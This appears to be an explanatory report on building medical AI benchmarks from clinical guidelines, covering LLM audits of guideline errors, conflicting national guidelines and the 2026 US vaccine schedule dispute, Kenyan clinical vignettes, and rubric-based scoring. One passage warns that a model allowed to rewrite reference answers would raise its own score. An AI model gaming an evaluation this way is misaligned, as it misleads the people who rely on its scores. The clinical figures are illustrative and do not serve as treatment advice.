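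Two specialists identified 30 substantive changes in the revision. They gave a model one point for predicting a change fully and half a point for predicting it partly:

| | Fully predicted | Partly predicted | Missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 11 | 2 | 17 | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 2 | 18 | 36.7% |

A third doctor, who did not know which model had written which answer, scored the two models at 38.3% and 35.0%. The models did well on the new classification of the disease but missed all four changes to radiotherapy. If used to flag outdated benchmark items, either model would have missed more than half of the changes.

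Both models also raised false alarms and tended to exaggerate the evidence. For instance, they predicted that a new drug combination would replace the standard one, while the panel listed the two as alternatives. They also presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the standard of care in Germany. When a model contradicts a guideline, it may be correctly using a newer trial or exaggerating the trial's importance, and somebody has to read the trial to find out which. The researchers acknowledge that the panel itself could have overlooked something.

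The models were much more reliable on narrow tasks. Given the names of 80 important cancer studies, o4-mini-high correctly retrieved 99.2% of the requested details, such as the number of patients and the main result. Gemini's accuracy rose from 82.3% to 94.8% when it could search the web. In the long update reports, o4-mini-high invented 12 studies, and it correctly reported 11 of 13 results in the first half but only 5 of 13 in the second.

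For the second test, in December 2025, Gemini searched 28 recently updated Onkopedia guidelines for errors and o4-mini-high filtered its list. The researchers then checked every remaining error and confirmed a median of 16.5 language errors per guideline, including misspelled names of chemotherapy regimens. Most guidelines also contained substantive errors, though none put patients in immediate danger. One was a faulty formula for the Sokal score, which doctors use to estimate risk in chronic myeloid leukemia. A doctor using the faulty formula could have classified a high-risk patient as low-risk and chosen the wrong first treatment. In another case, a guideline still described a drug use as off-label after regulators had approved it.

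Errors of this kind carry over into benchmarks. An item built on the faulty formula would have a wrong reference answer, and a model that calculated the score correctly would lose the point, as happened with the scripts behind MedCalc-Bench. Checking the sources first would be inexpensive. The audit cost less than 50 cents per guideline and took a reviewer 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, checking all 3,418 guidelines in CPGBench would cost at most about $1,700 and take 570 to 855 hours.

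Nobody knows how many errors the models missed, because the researchers did not reread the 28 guidelines in full. Both models are more than a year old, and current ones might find more errors. Designers should still not let a model change a reference on its own. If a model being tested can rewrite reference answers that differ from its own, its score will rise whether or not its own answers were right. The models looked for mistakes only when told to. While writing their update proposals, they copied an invalid trial registration number from a published paper and did not flag it.

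## What happens when guidelines disagree or do not fit the patient?

A benchmark's correct answer may depend on whose guideline the designer used. Suppose the 58-year-old woman's blood pressure is about 134 over 84 instead of 152 over 94. She has no other illness, and six months of exercise and less salt haven't lowered it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology define high blood pressure as 130 over 80 or above, and their 2025 guideline recommends a drug for someone like her. A doctor who follows the World Health Organization's guideline would not prescribe one, because at that level it recommends drugs only for people who have cardiovascular disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease, or who are at high risk of a heart attack or stroke.

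Guidelines also differ on screening ages. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74, while the British screening programme invites women every three years from 50 until they turn 71. If a model tells a healthy 44-year-old in Leeds to book a mammogram, its advice is sound under the American guideline, but her health service hasn't adopted it. The two bodies have mostly the same trial evidence but weigh false alarms and costs differently.

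*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) cites an analysis of guidelines on preventing cardiovascular disease in people who don't yet have it, in which only 44 of 124 clusters of related recommendations (35%) contained consistent advice. Outright contradiction is probably much rarer than inconsistency. *When Documents Disagree* (2026) compares 102 handbooks from 23 transplant centres. Where two handbooks answered the same question, 20.8% of the pairs diverged but only 0.2% contradicted each other. Handbooks aren't guidelines, but benchmark designers can expect the same problem, with many answers that differ in part and a few that cannot both be right.

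### Two schedules for childhood vaccines

For about 30 years, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal agency, and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), a medical society, agreed on childhood vaccines, so a benchmark designer could look up the American recommendation without choosing between them. On January 5, 2026, the CDC cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child from 17 to 11, according to a comparison of the schedules by Hasan (2026). Epocrates' *CDC intends to update childhood immunization schedule* (2026) reports that the CDC left the choice to parents and doctors for influenza, rotavirus and COVID-19.

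In its *Fact Sheet*, the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, attributes the change in vaccine schedule to a scientific review that compared the American schedule with those of other developed countries. The AAP objects that the change was not based on new scientific evidence, and it still recommends all the vaccines. At least 28 state health departments said they would follow the AAP, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pediatric group breaks with CDC's revised vaccine schedule*.

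On March 16, a federal court in Massachusetts stopped the CDC from implementing the new schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*. HHS appealed. In August the White House issued a new order on childhood vaccines, but KFF expects it to have little immediate effect (*The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, 2026).

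Consider an item that asks whether a healthy four-year-old should have a flu vaccine this year.

| Period | Federal schedule | AAP |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 5, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| January 5 to March 16, 2026 | Parents and doctor decide together | Yes |
| After March 16, 2026 | Court has suspended the change | Yes |

A benchmark designer who always used the federal schedule in force would have changed the answer twice in ten weeks. A model that had learned the earlier schedule would have been scored right, then wrong, then right again while giving the same advice. Version tracking would record the dates but would not settle which body the benchmark should follow.

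A benchmark designer could choose between the schedules by legal authority, but the HHS Secretary had dismissed every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee in June 2025, and the American Academy of Family Physicians notes that no medical organization endorsed the revised schedule. The designer could instead choose by evidence and ask each body for the review behind its recommendation, but this is harder because the two sides disagree about whether the evidence justified the change. A filter like the one for CPGBench, which checks for a reputable publisher and references to evidence, could easily accept both schedules.

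### What a single answer key does

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items and two respected bodies give different answers to 40 of them. One system always follows the first body and another always follows the second. The systems score 100% and 80% if the first body's answers are the key, and the scores are reversed if the second body's are. Neither system has made a mistake by the standards of the body it follows, but a reader who sees only the 80% score would think that a fifth of that system's advice was wrong.

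CPGBench can contain conflicting recommendations, because they come from nine countries or regions and two international organizations. Tan and colleagues told the model that wrote each conversation which country the recommendation came from and asked it to make the conversation fit that country. The system being tested can infer the country only if a clue to the patient's location appears before the point where the researchers cut the conversation. Otherwise, it has to guess which country's advice it will be graded against.

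The grading rule also favours hedging, because a reply that lists both the American and the WHO thresholds could earn the point under either answer key without telling the woman whose blood pressure is 134 over 84 whether to take a pill.

For Med Evidence Bench, Zhao and colleagues compared the populations and conditions covered by conflicting guidelines, including guidelines from different regions, and had independent experts settle what remained unclear. This careful comparison probably resolves some apparent conflicts. But when the benchmark keeps only one answer, readers of its scores can't see where another competent panel would have marked a response differently.

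A designer can avoid most conflicts between guidelines by stating the country and date in each question, which would suit a hospital's test of local practice. To compare models worldwide, the designer could accept any answer that matches a recognized body's current recommendation and record which body it matches. Leaving out disputed questions would be simpler, but the benchmark would then not test whether a model can identify the disagreement.

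### Results by country

Tan and colleagues found that the eight models they tested recognized more than half of the recommendations from each country and organization. These rates varied more by source for some models than for others. Judging by the published variances, the standard deviation across sources was about eight percentage points for Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, and about three for DeepSeek-R1. For every source, the models followed fewer recommendations than they recognized.

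Differences were larger when models had to name the guideline. Most models did best on guidelines from the United Kingdom, the United States and the WHO. GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models on titles from most places, but not from mainland China. Four of the eight models could not name any guideline by the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility, a small specialist body. This is probably because well-known publishers appear more often in training data and Chinese developers train on more Chinese documents.

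These comparisons don't show how well a model would serve patients in each country, because the guidelines cover different subjects. The WHO writes a great deal about prevention, the specialty in which models followed the most recommendations overall. A model could therefore look better suited to the WHO's advice than to Australia's because prevention is easier. Comparing countries within one specialty would remove some of this effect.

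The results of Med Evidence Bench also suggest that local knowledge affects scores. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, earned the most credit (0.344) on matching evidence, where the expected source is usually Chinese. OpenEvidence, an American product, did best on applying the evidence to the patient (0.702). In obstetrics and gynecology, Baichuan-M4 scored 0.533 on the short written cases, while the other nine systems scored between 0.124 and 0.262. Baichuan-M4 may know more medicine in that field, or it may know the Chinese guidelines better. Scoring the same answers against equivalent international guidelines would help separate these explanations.

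An adaptation of HealthBench for another country, such as JHealthBench-L, needs both translation and criteria that fit that country's drugs, referral routes and guidelines.

### The Kenyan vignettes

Advice can also agree with a guideline and still be useless because the clinic doesn't have the drug. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 507 cases from Kenyan practice, sampled from those written by nurses in three counties. Fifty-one doctors wrote answers to the same cases by hand, as if advising a nurse. Six experienced family physicians, working in pairs, then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who had written them.

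| Quality (higher is better) | Doctors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| Leaving out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
| Limited harm if followed | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 |
| Little irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 |
| Fit with local culture and resources | 4.33 | up to 4.86 |

The doctors were not a strong comparison group. More than half had less than a year of experience, and they were writing short advice for a trained nurse, who wouldn't need every step spelled out. The doctors' median answer was 100 words, compared with 377 to 1,015 for the models. The models were told to answer as a professor of primary care in Kenya and to use local guidelines, while the doctors never saw the scoring criteria. Mwaniki and colleagues say the two tasks were not meant to be equivalent.

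Still, brevity probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The raters saw more potential for harm in the doctors' answers, even though the researchers had already removed 231 poor or incomplete ones from the larger pool. Mwaniki and colleagues suggest that some low scores may reflect sensible adjustments to what a clinic can afford. If that were the main reason, the doctors should have scored higher than the models on fit with local resources, and they did not. But the raters could not check what each clinic had in stock, so this is weak evidence against the suggestion.

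The study mostly shows that the models write thorough answers. All five scored so high that their ratings barely differed, even though one, Google's MedGemma, is small enough to run on modest hardware. Some of the same researchers worked on the randomized trial in Nairobi, where advice from a language model did not clearly change how often treatment failed.

The rating standard is the weakest part. Raters judged alignment with "established medical guidelines and evidence" without a named guideline to compare each answer with, so the 2.86 is a doctor's opinion about guideline adherence. Two raters often disagreed. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts near misses as partial agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.55 depending on the quality being rated and who had written the answer. To give raters a fixed standard, the benchmark could link each case to Kenya's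 national guidelines and list acceptable substitutes for when the first-choice drug is out of stock.

### Patients with several diseases

Most guidelines cover one disease, but many older patients have several. In a 2005 *JAMA* paper, Boyd and colleagues described an imaginary 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic lung disease. A doctor who followed the guideline for each disease would have prescribed her 12 medicines, at $406 a month, along with a complicated daily routine. A benchmark that tests one recommendation at a time could give a system full marks for suggesting each of those drugs without checking the combined prescription.

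Xie and Du looked for such conflicts in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that treat diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. They had a language model translate each recommendation into a logical rule with conditions and an action. After experts corrected the rules, a solver program checked whether the same patient could meet the conditions of two rules with opposite actions.

The solver found only 37 pairs of rules that gave opposite advice about exactly the same patients. In another 115 pairs, advice for a subgroup contradicted the general advice. In 2,442 pairs, by far the most common type, the rules conflicted only for patients who met both sets of conditions. For example, one rule may recommend the drug to protect the kidneys, while another warns against it because the patient's blood pressure is low. Counting pairs exaggerates the problem somewhat, since one warning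 can conflict with dozens of recommendations, and doctors already know that a warning usually takes priority.

Language models were poor at spotting these conflicts. When researchers showed them pairs of rules mixed with unrelated ones, the models caught fewer than one conflict in five, and GPT-5's F1 score for conflicts was 0.298. The automated pipeline scored 0.861 without human correction, even though about 20% of its translated rules contained an error. The test favours the pipeline, however. Xie and Du built it from the pipeline's output and experts then corrected it, so any conflict the pipeline had missed completely was unlikely to be included.

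A benchmark designer could use the same method in reverse, by finding two recommendations that clash and writing a case about a patient to whom both apply. If neither panel had considered the combination, no guideline would contain the answer, so doctors would have to agree on one or accept several as correct.

Sometimes a single fact about a patient makes a recommended drug unsafe. ACE inhibitors are among the WHO's first-choice drugs for high blood pressure, but they can seriously harm a fetus. If a 34-year-old woman with a pressure of 152 over 94 is trying to get pregnant, a rubric that rewards any first-choice drug would give credit for a dangerous answer. Benchmark designers need to check each item for contraindications as well as for the conditions stated in the recommendation.

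### Scoring a justified departure

Scoring one choice as the only right answer turns a conditional recommendation into a strong one, which the panel decided not to make. The federal vaccine schedule of January 2026 raised a similar issue, because if the official advice is that parents and doctor should decide, neither "vaccinate" nor "don't vaccinate" is a complete answer.

Take a 66-year-old man with diabetes whose blood pressure is about 134 over 84. The WHO conditionally recommends a drug for him. But he has fallen twice after feeling faint on standing, and he tells the doctor that he doesn't want another pill. A rubric for this item, with invented weights, could have four criteria:

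- says that a drug is an option for him (2 points)
- explains the likely benefit and the risk of more falls (2 points)
- reaches a decision and justifies it with facts from his case (3 points)
- arranges to measure his pressure again (1 point)

| Reply | Key: "start a drug" | Rubric, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Explains both options, starts a low dose because of his diabetes, checks him in two weeks | 1 | 8 |
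| Explains both options, waits because of his falls and his wishes, checks him in three months | 0 | 8 |
| "Start a blood pressure drug." | 1 | 2 |
| "Your blood pressure is fine." | 0 | 0 |

With the single answer key, the careful decision to wait scores no higher than false reassurance, and the bare instruction scores the same as a full explanation. The rubric gives credit for either decision but still scores good replies above bad ones.

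Such a rubric can become too generous if a grader accepts any excuse for ignoring a recommendation, so the designer should list the acceptable reasons before seeing any answers, such as falls, a contraindication, a short life expectancy or an informed preference. The list should be shorter for a strong recommendation. If the woman with a blood pressure of 152 over 94 refuses a drug, the rubric can check whether the system explained the risk of stroke, asked why she objects, offered alternatives and suggested another appointment. A system that only agreed with her would lose most of the points.

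Designers often have the information they need to do this. Zhao and colleagues stored the strength of each recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. In CPGBench, reviewers checked a sample of the strengths that GPT-4o had recorded and found about 94% fully correct. Designers could therefore use a strict rule for strong recommendations and a rubric like this one for conditional ones. If a panel published no strength, a doctor would have to decide which rule applies.

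### Questions no panel has answered

Documents more often fail to address a question than disagree about it. In *When Documents Disagree*, at least one of the two handbooks did not address the question in 96.2% of comparisons. Guidelines also have gaps, as in the GAPS item on a pregnant woman with lung nodules, for which Chen and colleagues had a language model infer the reference answer. Another option is to score answers against the spread of experts' opinions.

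Medical schools have done this for years with script concordance tests. Each question describes a case and a plan, adds a new fact, and asks how the fact changes the plan, on a scale from −2 (much less appropriate) to +2 (much more appropriate). A panel of experts answers first, without discussion. A test-taker's credit for an answer is

credit = number of experts who chose that answer ÷ number who chose the most popular answer

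Suppose a doctor is considering an early follow-up CT scan for a woman with several small lung nodules and then learns that she is in her second trimester. Fifteen invented experts rate the scan:

| Rating | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

A system that answers −1 earns full credit, and one that answers −2 earns half. The experts themselves would average (4 × 0.5 + 8 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.125) ÷ 15, or about 0.71. A model that scores 0.71 on such questions is therefore doing as well as a typical panel member, so scores are hard to interpret without a human comparison.

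McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, gave ten models 750 questions of this kind. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at about 68%, but the models did not reach the level of senior residents or fully trained doctors. They chose the ends of the scale too often and rarely answered that a new fact made no difference. Those models are now old, but the study tested whether a system revises its judgment by the right amount when given a new fact, which guideline-based items seldom do.

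With this method, a cautious test-taker can score fairly well by avoiding the ends of the scale, whatever the case. Experts may also disagree because some of them are wrong, and then the test gives partial credit for a mistake. In the example, a system that rates the scan more appropriate because the woman is pregnant still earns 0.125. Designers could have the panel discuss the outlying answers afterwards and remove credit for any that would put a patient in danger.
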